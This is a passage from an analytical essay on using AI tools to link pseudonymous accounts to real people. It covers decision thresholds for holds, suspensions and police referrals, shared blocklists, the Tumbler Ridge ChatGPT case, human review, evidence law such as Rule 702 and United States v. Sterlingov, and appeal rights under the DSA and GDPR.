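The formula treats each decision as final, although a site can lift a hold in a minute and nobody can withdraw a name that other websites have copied. The formula also leaves out what the site may learn by waiting. If the forum's login records will arrive next week, a hold lets the site decide with better evidence.

A hold harms an innocent owner more the longer it lasts. If each day does as much harm as the first and the benefit stays the same, a nine-day hold needs the same 90% confidence in the match as a suspension. Holds should therefore expire unless someone renews them for a stated reason. The harm also depends on timing. Instagram's 90-minute suspension of No Kings fell on the coalition's national day of action.

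Acting against Dana can also harm other people. Her clients may depend on code in her account, and a police search would affect everyone she lives with. These harms belong in C, just as the losses of kestrel_9's future victims belong in B.

The company that sets the threshold bears little of the harm from either mistake. Suppose a wrongful suspension does nine units of harm, but the site loses only one, through a complaint and a departing customer. If the company considers only its own losses, it will suspend people at 50% instead of 90%, and about half of those near the cut-off will be innocent. Lawsuits can make the company pay for some of the harm. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting, says it goes to court so that people aren't "left bearing the costs of corporate wrongdoing" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). But a company that expects lawsuits over missed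 attackers, and not over wrongful suspensions, has a reason to set its threshold too low.

Even a well-chosen threshold allows some wrongful suspensions. If a site suspends 1,000 accounts that each have a 90% chance of belonging to a threat actor, about 100 of the owners are innocent. The suspensions protect potential victims but harm those 100 people, which is a reason to give each of them a way to appeal. An appeal process that works also lowers C.

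### Shared blocklists

Companies that ban an account may pass on what they know, as Anthropic does. OpenAI uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to detect child sexual abuse material, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). OpenAI argues in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) that fighting online predators requires coordination across organisations.

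Platforms have good reasons to share information, since a predator banned from one can move to another and no company sees everything. A list of known abuse images is fairly safe to share because recipients can compare the files, but a list of accounts or people is riskier because each entry is somebody's judgment and recipients usually can't see the evidence.

Suppose five sites act on the same entry. If each suspension did the same good and the same harm, the benefit B and the harm C would both be five times as large, and the threshold would stay at 90%. But C probably grows faster than B, because a professional criminal expects to lose accounts and keeps spares, while an innocent person who loses all five has no alternative left. If the harm is ten times as large and the benefit three times, the threshold rises to 97%.

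Corrections also often fail to reach everyone who uses a list. In 2018 Twitter apparently restricted accounts based on a list that Reddit had corrected three weeks earlier. Each entry in a shared list should therefore state which claim it makes, how likely the claim is, where the evidence came from and when the entry expires. The list's owner should send every correction to everyone who received the original. Recipients should count an entry as one clue, no matter how many other companies have copied it.

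### The case for acting fast

Delay can do great harm, because a two-day review would come too late to stop thefts like those Anthropic described in September 2026. In one breach, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. At a technology company, the thieves took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records.

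When a theft is under way, B is much larger than 1. If stopping it does 20 times as much good as a brief hold does harm, a hold is worthwhile at a probability of only 5%. But these cases show only the damage that was done, so they don't establish how much the bans prevented or how large B usually is.

Anthropic could see the attackers using Claude to steal data, and it could stop that activity without knowing who they were. The need to stop a theft quickly doesn't justify rushing to name a person. No comparable activity is happening on Dana's account, where the only evidence is that she resembles someone else.

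Some operations do much less damage. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the campaign promoting the International Burke Institute seemed to have reached relatively small audiences. If closing an account in such a campaign does a tenth as much good as in the table, but a wrongful closure does as much harm as before, the threshold for suspension rises from 90% to about 99%.

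Another argument for speed is that experienced investigators rarely get it wrong. In 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike noticed clusters of KVMs, devices for controlling several computers from one console, on its customers' networks. They were a sign of "laptop farms", where someone in the United States looks after work computers that North Koreans operate remotely. CrowdStrike told the FBI and confirmed malicious insiders at more than 150 organisations, half of which had lost data. TechTarget's *How to spot and expose fraudulent North Korean IT workers* (2025) quotes Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, on the customers the firm notified: "every single one was a true positive."

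If 150 independent notifications were all correct, precision was probably at least 98%, which would justify suspending a worker's access at once. Showing 99% would take about 300 correct notifications. But CrowdStrike sells this kind of detection, and Meyers's evidence was conversations with the employers, not the workers. The 150 are also the cases CrowdStrike confirmed, and the article doesn't mention how many suspicions the company dropped before notifying anyone.

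The result applies only to CrowdStrike's method, which started from unusual hardware that the employer could check. The same article lists other warning signs, including VPN use, a slow connection, missed meetings and poor performance. Many honest remote workers show several of these, so an employer who acted on them could not expect results close to CrowdStrike's.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

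OpenAI's handling of one ChatGPT account has become the main example of the harm from doing too little. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account for possible violence, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself.

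OpenAI had identified the right account. The dispute is about how dangerous its owner seemed and what the company should have done. Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI's threshold for a referral to police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the company was restrained about referrals because a police visit can distress a user. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning".

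The ban achieved little, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Closing an account can stop someone from misusing the service, but it does nothing about what they may do elsewhere, which is the danger a referral addresses.

O'Leary's letter said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user might qualify for referral without discussing a target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Detecting returning users is a form of account matching, and a wrong match would lead OpenAI to treat an innocent new user as someone it had banned for violence.

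Victims, their families and the province are now suing. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported 30 new complaints in September. One complaint, which a victim's husband amended on 8 December, alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the company twice rejected the recommendation. *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies that its image or valuation influenced the decision. No court has ruled on the allegations.

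OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In December, the company asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argues that it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The apology and the motion can be consistent, since a company can regret a decision that the law allowed. The court will hear the motion in February 2027.

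OpenAI also points out that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence about how the chatbot answered her, but they don't settle whether the company should have noticed someone who needed so many refusals.

### How many people to report

The 99% threshold for a police referral applies to an ordinary suspicion of fraud or hacking. A threat to life makes B far larger. If preventing a mass shooting does 999 times as much good as a needless police visit does harm, the threshold falls to 0.1%. At that probability, police would make about 999 needless visits for each attacker they found.

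The formula assumes that each referral does the same good however many there are, but this stops being true as referrals increase. Police who receive a thousand weak reports will investigate few of them properly, and may be slow to reach the important one. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). paNOW reported that she wants any reporting law to be narrow enough to protect users' privacy while still covering serious safety concerns.

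The harm also depends on how the police respond. A phone call to a worried parent harms an innocent person much less than an armed search does. A company can reduce C by reporting exactly what it saw and how unsure it is, although it can't control what the police do next.

A bill the Canadian government introduced in June would create a Digital Safety Act (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026). The act would require companies to report their criteria for notifying police (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). Knowing the criteria would help, but the public also needs to know how often they lead to mistakes.

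OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. It didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures.

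One case that OpenAI cited as a success is contested. Rijo reports that the company passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly used ChatGPT over two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to a man being jailed over an incomplete record of his conversations. Because an arrest doesn't settle which happened, counting arrests would be a poor way to measure whether referrals are right.

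### What human review must include

OpenAI, like many companies, has people check what its automated systems flag. This helps only if the reviewers can tell correct matches from wrong ones. Suppose they approve 95% of the correct matches that a tool returns and 80% of the wrong ones. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and raises Dana's probability from 73% to only 76%. If they approve 90% of the correct matches and 10% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 96%. A company can test its reviewers by mixing matches it knows are wrong into their normal work.

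Reviewers need enough time to disagree with the tool. Screening a million accounts in the earlier example produced about 1,000 wrong matches. At one minute each, a reviewer could check them in about 17 hours, but would have time to read little more than the tool's explanation. At an hour each, one person would need about six months. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that "cannot keep up" with disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. If reviewers can't keep up, the company should run fewer searches or raise the cut-off, because hurrying reviewers would leave wrong matches in place.

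Reviewers also need the authority to act on their conclusions. A reviewer who can close an account but needs a manager's permission to clear one will tend to close it. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers can dismiss a flag, escalate it or find a violation, which gives them a real choice. The allegation that OpenAI twice overruled its investigators is unproven, but it shows why anyone who overrules a reviewer should record their own name and reasons. The same applies when a manager wants to ban someone the reviewer has cleared.

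Reviewers need to see the original evidence, not just a summary written by the tool. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. In Dana's case, reviewers would need both accounts' dated posts, the login records and the scores of the runners-up. Companies have good privacy reasons to limit what reviewers can read, as OpenAI does. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers see more of the record as the proposed response gets harsher, so that nobody refers Dana to the police without having read her side of the exchanges.

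Finally, reviewers must see the case against the match. OpenAI asks reviewers to assess context, but its policy doesn't mention writing down an innocent explanation. Dana's reviewer should get the list of rival explanations, the tool's error rates for security testers, and the record of kestrel_9 answering a buyer while Dana was on stage. For a suspension or anything harsher, a second person could be assigned to argue that she is innocent. The file isn't ready for a decision if it contains only similarities and that person therefore can't find the strongest evidence in her favour.

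## Using a match in court

If the developer site reports Dana, the police can treat the match as a lead, meaning a reason to investigate further, and can drop it without explaining why. The match becomes evidence when a prosecutor offers it to a court as proof, and the defence can then challenge it.

Prosecutors can often avoid that step. If the match leads police to login records and a laptop, they can build the case on those and never mention the tool. The defence may then not learn that a dozen other security testers scored almost as high as Dana. In a similar case, State v. Arteaga (2023), police had found a robbery suspect through facial recognition, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence was entitled to details of the search, including the tool's error rates.

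### What each standard of proof allows

The law generally asks for stronger proof as the consequences get worse. These are the main standards in the United States:

| Standard | What it requires | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to a crime, and not just a hunch | A brief stop for questioning, and a pat-down if officers suspect a weapon |
| Probable cause | A fair probability, given all the facts | An arrest, or a warrant to search a home and its devices |
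| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Damages in a lawsuit, and often the forfeiture of property |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Proof that leaves a juror no reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction and prison |

Police can therefore seize every device in Dana's home and hold her in a cell on less proof than she would need to win a lawsuit against them. In 2011 British police arrested an innocent man, Nigel Lang, because someone had typed an extra digit into an IP address.

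The balance of probabilities means a probability above 50%, but courts resist giving numbers for the other standards of proof. In Maryland v. Pringle (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three when none would say whose it was. The US Supreme Court upheld Pringle's arrest and said that probable cause cannot be turned into percentages because it depends on all the circumstances.

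One reason for this caution is that lawyers may invent a number when asked for one. In People v. Collins (1968), witnesses to a robbery described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache, in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor guessed how common each trait was, multiplied the guesses and told the jury that one couple in 12 million would fit. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the guesses had no evidence behind them, the traits were not independent (men with beards often have moustaches), and even a rare description could fit another couple. A prosecutor could repeat this mistake with an AI tool's list of traits that Dana and kestrel_9 share.

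The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used an imaginary rodeo to raise a different problem. The rodeo has 1,000 spectators but sold only 499 tickets, so any spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. A lawsuit against any one of them would meet the standard on paper, but few people think the organisers should win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid. Dana's case is somewhat different because the tool compared her own posts, but the probability attached to her match still comes largely from how the tool performed on other people.

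Numbers are still useful for spotting a case that is too weak. For example, if the developer site found Dana by screening its million users, police asking for a warrant should tell the judge that only about 2.4% of such matches are right.

### The US test for expert evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must help the jury, be based on enough facts or data, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, explains that many courts used to let the jury consider these requirements when deciding how much weight to give the testimony. Since 2023, the rule has stated that the judge must first find that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

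Judges assess reliability with questions from the Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana lists five: whether anyone has tested the technique, whether it has been through peer review and publication, what its error rate is, whether any standards control how people use it, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

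Account matching by language model would do poorly on at least two of these. Its best test results come from programmers and film fans, so its error rate on crime forums is unknown. There are also no agreed standards for using it, even though Desai and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone can greatly affect its precision.

A poor answer doesn't automatically exclude the evidence. The drafting committee's note on the 2023 amendment, which Norton Rose Fulbright quotes, says judges should receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible".

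### The Bitcoin Fog case

In United States v. Sterlingov, a court had to consider a tool for linking pseudonyms whose error rate nobody had measured. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools customers' bitcoin so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money went where. According to L33tz and Baydakova, the US government said Bitcoin Fog had handled nearly $336 million, including $78 million connected with darknet markets. Police arrested Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, in Los Angeles in April 2021 and accused him of running the mixer.

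Every bitcoin payment is public, but the record shows only addresses, which are long strings of characters. Investigators used Reactor, software from the company Chainalysis, to work out which addresses belonged to the same actor. Money Laundering News (2024) describes its three methods:

- Co-spending: if one payment draws on several addresses, the software assumes that one actor controls them all, because the sender needs the private key, a kind of password, for each.
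- Behaviour: the software looks for patterns of transactions that are specific to one service.
- Outside information: data leaks, court documents and exchanges' records connect a group of addresses to a name.

The government's experts used Chainalysis's Reactor software to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog. The defence called it "junk science" that lacked peer review and a known error rate. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), Judge Randolph Moss accepted that not all of the methods had been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not record an error rate in one place. He admitted the testimony anyway because he found substantial evidence that the software was reliable and, if anything, conservative in its attributions.

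Some of that evidence came from Luke Scholl, an FBI analyst who had used Reactor since 2016. He testified that when investigators subpoenaed exchanges, the records consistently matched the software's results. He had also traced undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog by hand and got the same result. A cooperating defendant had reviewed a set of grouped addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct. Sterlingov had acknowledged that Reactor correctly linked Bitcoin Fog to his accounts.

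This is good evidence that the software is usually right, but it doesn't show how often the software is wrong. The subpoenas could have produced an error rate if someone had counted the checks and the disagreements. The 99.9146% figure comes from one person's review. If it held for all 900,000 addresses, about 770 would be wrong, and the errors might not be spread evenly. Some bitcoin users deliberately combine their payments in one transaction, called a CoinJoin. If the software mistook a CoinJoin for one person's spending, it could merge the addresses of several strangers.

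The ruling gives only limited support to AI account matching. Co-spending works for a reason that a jury can understand, and Moss pointed out that anyone could check a result with the public data, "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". Nobody can check why a language model chose Dana over another tester that way. Besides Reactor, prosecutors also had forum posts, internet address records and material found in Sterlingov's possession as evidence against him.

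A jury convicted Sterlingov on 12 March 2024, and the court sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison. *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence* (Keely, 2025) reports that he appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not tied him to a crime in Washington, D.C., and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence. The hearing in May 2026 was mainly about the first argument, but Index.vn reports that the defence also criticised the FBI's "IP overlap" method, which looks for accounts that used the same internet addresses, for lacking error rates, and that one judge pressed the issue. The same weakness could matter for Dana, because the best evidence linking her to kestrel_9 is a set of logins from one home connection.

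The appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Appeals courts generally defer to trial judges on expert evidence, so the ruling doesn't require every judge to admit a similar tool.

### Testimony about who wrote a text

Courts have been more sceptical of authorship evidence. In 1996 the FBI got a warrant to search Theodore Kaczynski's Montana cabin partly by comparing his letters and essays with the Unabomber's published manifesto. Agents found extensive evidence there that he was the bomber, and a judge later refused to exclude it. In United States v. Van Wyk (2000), the judge let James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on that comparison, describe similarities and differences in the writing of disputed documents. He could not say who the author was, because the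 method had no known error rate or recognised standards.

The two decisions are consistent because the comparison in the Unabomber case helped justify a search that could confirm or refute it, while in Van Wyk a jury might have treated the agent's opinion as the answer. Under the Van Wyk approach, an expert could show a jury the phrases that Dana and kestrel_9 share but could not present the tool's conclusion that they are one person.

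In 2008 an English jury heard the linguist Malcolm Coulthard compare text messages from the phone of Jenny Nicholl, who had disappeared, with her own earlier messages and those of David Hodgson. The messages fit Hodgson's habits better, and the jury convicted him of her murder. Comparing a few possible writers is much easier than finding one author among a million.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, by contrast, advised in 2015 that experts should report a likelihood ratio and leave the probability of guilt to the court. The ratio in the screening example was 500, which is "moderately strong support" on the network's scale of phrases. Jurors could easily take this to mean that Dana is probably kestrel_9, so they also need to hear how large the search was.

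English judges have doubted whether experts should use such ratios without good data. In R v T (2010), an expert used a likelihood ratio to judge how well a suspect's trainers matched marks at a murder scene, but his report didn't show the calculation. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and criticised using a formula when the footwear statistics were so uncertain. Many statisticians objected that an expert who avoids the formula still guesses how common the shoes are, but hides the guess. Both sides have a point, and an expert on account matching could satisfy both by publishing the calculation and the test results behind it, including results on security testers.

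### When nobody explains the tool

A prosecutor might have the officer who ran the tool read out its answer instead of calling an expert. Furman warns that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to AI output presented this way, and that an AI process can't be cross-examined.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that would need an expert if a person gave it, except the output of basic scientific instruments. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and a few thought there was not yet a problem to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that AI evidence was already appearing in court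 without experts, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and redrafted it. The new draft covers only AI and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer, with other proof accepted only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side. According to Proskauer, a higher committee sent the rule back for further study in June. Lexvisio (2026) reported plans for a conference with technical experts on 15 October.

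The rule is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, Dana's lawyer would have to persuade a judge to apply Rule 702 or exclude the output on other grounds.

### What the EU AI Act requires of police tools

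The EU's AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, or to profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works, disclose its accuracy, and build in logging and human oversight. Police forces that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the systems.

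These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It still allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

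Only some police systems are high-risk, and it isn't clear whether account matching is one of them. A tool that works out a person's job, town and hobbies from their posts looks like profiling, while one that only compares punctuation may not. A platform that runs the same tool for its own purposes is probably outside the police category, in which case it could pass Dana's name to the police without having met any of these requirements.

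### The file for a defence expert

A defence expert can retest a match only if investigators have kept the material. The best-known guidance on preserving online evidence is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020. It advises investigators to save each page's web address, source code, full appearance, media and metadata, and to record who collected it and when. It also advises them to calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and to work on a copy and leave the original untouched. The hash can show that a post hasn't changed since an investigator saved it, but not who wrote it.

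The protocol predates the use of language models to match accounts, so an investigator needs to keep more than the posts:

| Keep | So that a defence expert can check |
|---|---|
| All the posts the tool read from both accounts, with hashes | Whether someone left out posts that didn't fit |
| The candidate pool, and the reason for choosing it | Whether the real seller might be missing from it |
| The model's exact version, prompts, settings and access route | Whether the search gives the same result again |
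| The full output of every run, including runs that named nobody | Whether the investigator picked a convenient answer |
| The runners-up and their scores | How far ahead of the others Dana was |
| The cut-off, and the date someone set it | Whether it moved after Dana's name came up |
| Test results with counts, including results on security testers | How often the tool is wrong about people like Dana |
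| A log of who reviewed the match and what they had already seen | Whether the reviewer knew the tool's answer first |
| Evidence that points away from Dana | Whether anyone followed it up |

Some of this can disappear quickly, because under an arrangement called zero data retention, an AI provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the US Justice Department told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did, and gave zero data retention as an example of a concern. The memo is about companies under investigation and creates no new duties, but police who use such a service should save everything themselves.

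AI providers withdraw old models, so the search that produced a match may be impossible to repeat exactly by the time of a trial. Investigators can reduce this risk by repeating the search with a downloadable model and storing a copy of the model. The pool of accounts searched contains other people's data, so a judge may need to limit who can see it.

With the full file, the expert can delete Dana's account from the pool and run the search again, the same test that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on the Netflix records. If the tool then returns another security tester with almost the same score, the jury should hear about it.

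## Telling the affected person and hearing the appeal

Most people whom a tool links to a threat actor never reach a court, where a defendant gets a lawyer and a judge can order the police to hand over the file. They get an email saying the company has closed their account, and perhaps an appeal form.

### What a reply requires

Suppose the developer site has suspended Dana's account. To contest the link, she needs six things:

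1. Notice that the site has acted and that she can appeal.
2. The specific claim. She can't answer "suspicious activity", but she can answer "you operate the account kestrel_9".
3. Enough of the evidence to rebut it, such as the dates and times of kestrel_9's posts.
4. A reviewer who took no part in the first decision.
5. A deadline for the answer.
6. Correction of the label everywhere the site has sent it.

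All six fit in a short message:

> On 9 March we suspended your account because we believe you also operate kestrel_9, an account that sells stolen customer data on a forum. We based this on similarities an AI tool found between the two accounts' posts, and on logins to both accounts from the same home connection on 3, 11 and 19 February. You can reply until 9 September. Someone who has not worked on this case will answer within ten days of your reply. We have passed our finding to two other companies and will tell them the outcome.

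Dana could reply that two other people use her home connection, or send the programme of the conference where she was speaking when kestrel_9 answered a buyer. The site may not have thought to look for either.

### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, makes some of these things legal duties. Four of its articles matter most here, and the Council of the EU (2022) published the text of the last three in the version that became law:

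- Article 15 requires companies to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and their possible rate of error.
- Article 17 requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when a company restricts someone's content or account. It must give the facts relied on, any use of automation and the ways to appeal.
- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, which can't come from automation alone.
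- Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to obey.

These rights leave gaps for someone in Dana's position. Article 15 doesn't say which error rate to publish, so a platform could give a single accuracy figure that doesn't show how often its tool names someone when no true match exists. Article 20 doesn't require a new reviewer or set a fixed deadline for the answer. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

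The largest gap is in the scope of Article 17, which covers restrictions that a company imposes because the information a user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. If the site suspends Dana for what kestrel_9 did on another website, it could argue that Article 17 doesn't apply because the suspension isn't based on anything she posted. Article 18 requires a company to tell the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but doesn't require it to tell the suspect.

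The Digital Services Act fits AI companies poorly. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, so being designated a search engine doesn't by itself give a banned ChatGPT user a right to complain under them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some features of Claude.ai as within the act's scope.

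### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whether or not the company is a platform. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

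Companies usually reply that a person makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A vendor's match could also count as an automated decision if the developer site nearly always follows it. If reviewers approve 80% of a tool's wrong matches, as in the earlier example, their review would be weak evidence of human judgment.

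The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied this reasoning to moderation in a consultation draft. EDPB (2025) says a decision still counts as automated if the human involvement isn't meaningful. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, objected that the draft seemed to treat most automated enforcement as falling under Article 22, which it called excessive.

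Bitkom has a point about minor measures, since hiding a spam comment has little effect on anyone. But the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accepts that even the order in which a platform shows posts may be such a decision when the consequences are serious. Closing an account that someone earns a living from is a much clearer case.

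National courts have applied Article 22 to accusations like the one against Dana. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

### American cases on wrongful labels

American law has no general counterpart to these rights. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites that moderate content, and courts have mostly read it as barring lawsuits over closed accounts. The closest precedents are about credit reports and terrorism watchlists.

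In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and the credit bureau TransUnion reported that Ramirez's name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files.

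In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could seek damages in federal court for the careless matching, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had not suffered a concrete harm, because nobody outside the company had seen the label. By this reasoning, Dana would have a weak case if the site only kept a note calling her a data thief, and a stronger one if it sent the note to other companies. Ramirez also sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers credit bureaus and probably not a developer site.

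The watchlist cases concern whether the government must tell people why they were listed. In Latif v. Holder (2014), US citizens and permanent residents whom airlines had refused to board challenged a government policy of neither confirming nor denying that they were on the No Fly List. Judge Anna Brown ruled that the policy violated their right to due process. She required the government to give them notice and reasons, and suggested that it could provide an unclassified summary or show the secret evidence to lawyers with security clearance. The government began telling Americans whether they were on the list and, where it could, why. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the new procedure for the remaining plaintiffs, although the government withheld some reasons and offered no live hearing.

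Due process binds the government, so Dana could cite this case against the FBI but not against a company. The case does show that some explanation is possible even when the evidence is secret.

### Correcting every copy

In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. Judge William Alsup compared an entry like hers to a bad credit report that never goes away, because it spreads from one government database to another. He ordered the government to trace the mistake through its records, correct them and certify that it had done so.

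Two laws give individuals a narrower version of that order. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. If it deletes an item, the person can ask it to notify anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if the recipient was an employer. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must also name those recipients if the person asks.

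Some copies of the accusation are harder to correct. If the developer site used Dana's account as an example to train a filter, it has to remove the example and retrain the filter. If the site published her name, a language model may have learned the accusation, and a retraction won't reliably remove it from the model.

Restoring an account also doesn't withdraw the claim. The government took Yonas Fikre, an American, off the No Fly List without explanation and argued that this ended his lawsuit. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Dana should therefore get a statement that the site no longer believes she is kestrel_9, and the site should record that finding where its detection tools will read it. Otherwise they could link her to kestrel_9 again.

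### How appeals work in Europe

Europeans have a right to complain to platforms, and have contested 165 million moderation decisions this way. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). The contested decisions include removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspended accounts, so 30% isn't the reversal rate for accusations like the one against Dana.

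The overturn rate varies too much between platforms to measure accuracy. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that very large platforms reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. A high rate could mean careless first decisions or generous reviewers, and a low one could mean accurate decisions or reviewers who rarely reverse mistakes.

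People who keep appealing can also lose the right to be heard for a time. The DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the processing of complaints from users who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in that half-year, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. Someone who gets a vague notice can do little but repeat the same denial, which could look unfounded to the platform.

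Few cases go further. Platforms reported 14,989 disputes before outside bodies in the same period, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that they decided. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Ireland, began accepting disputes over account suspensions in June 2025, and they quickly became its most common kind. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives the results up to March 2026:

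| Stage | Number |
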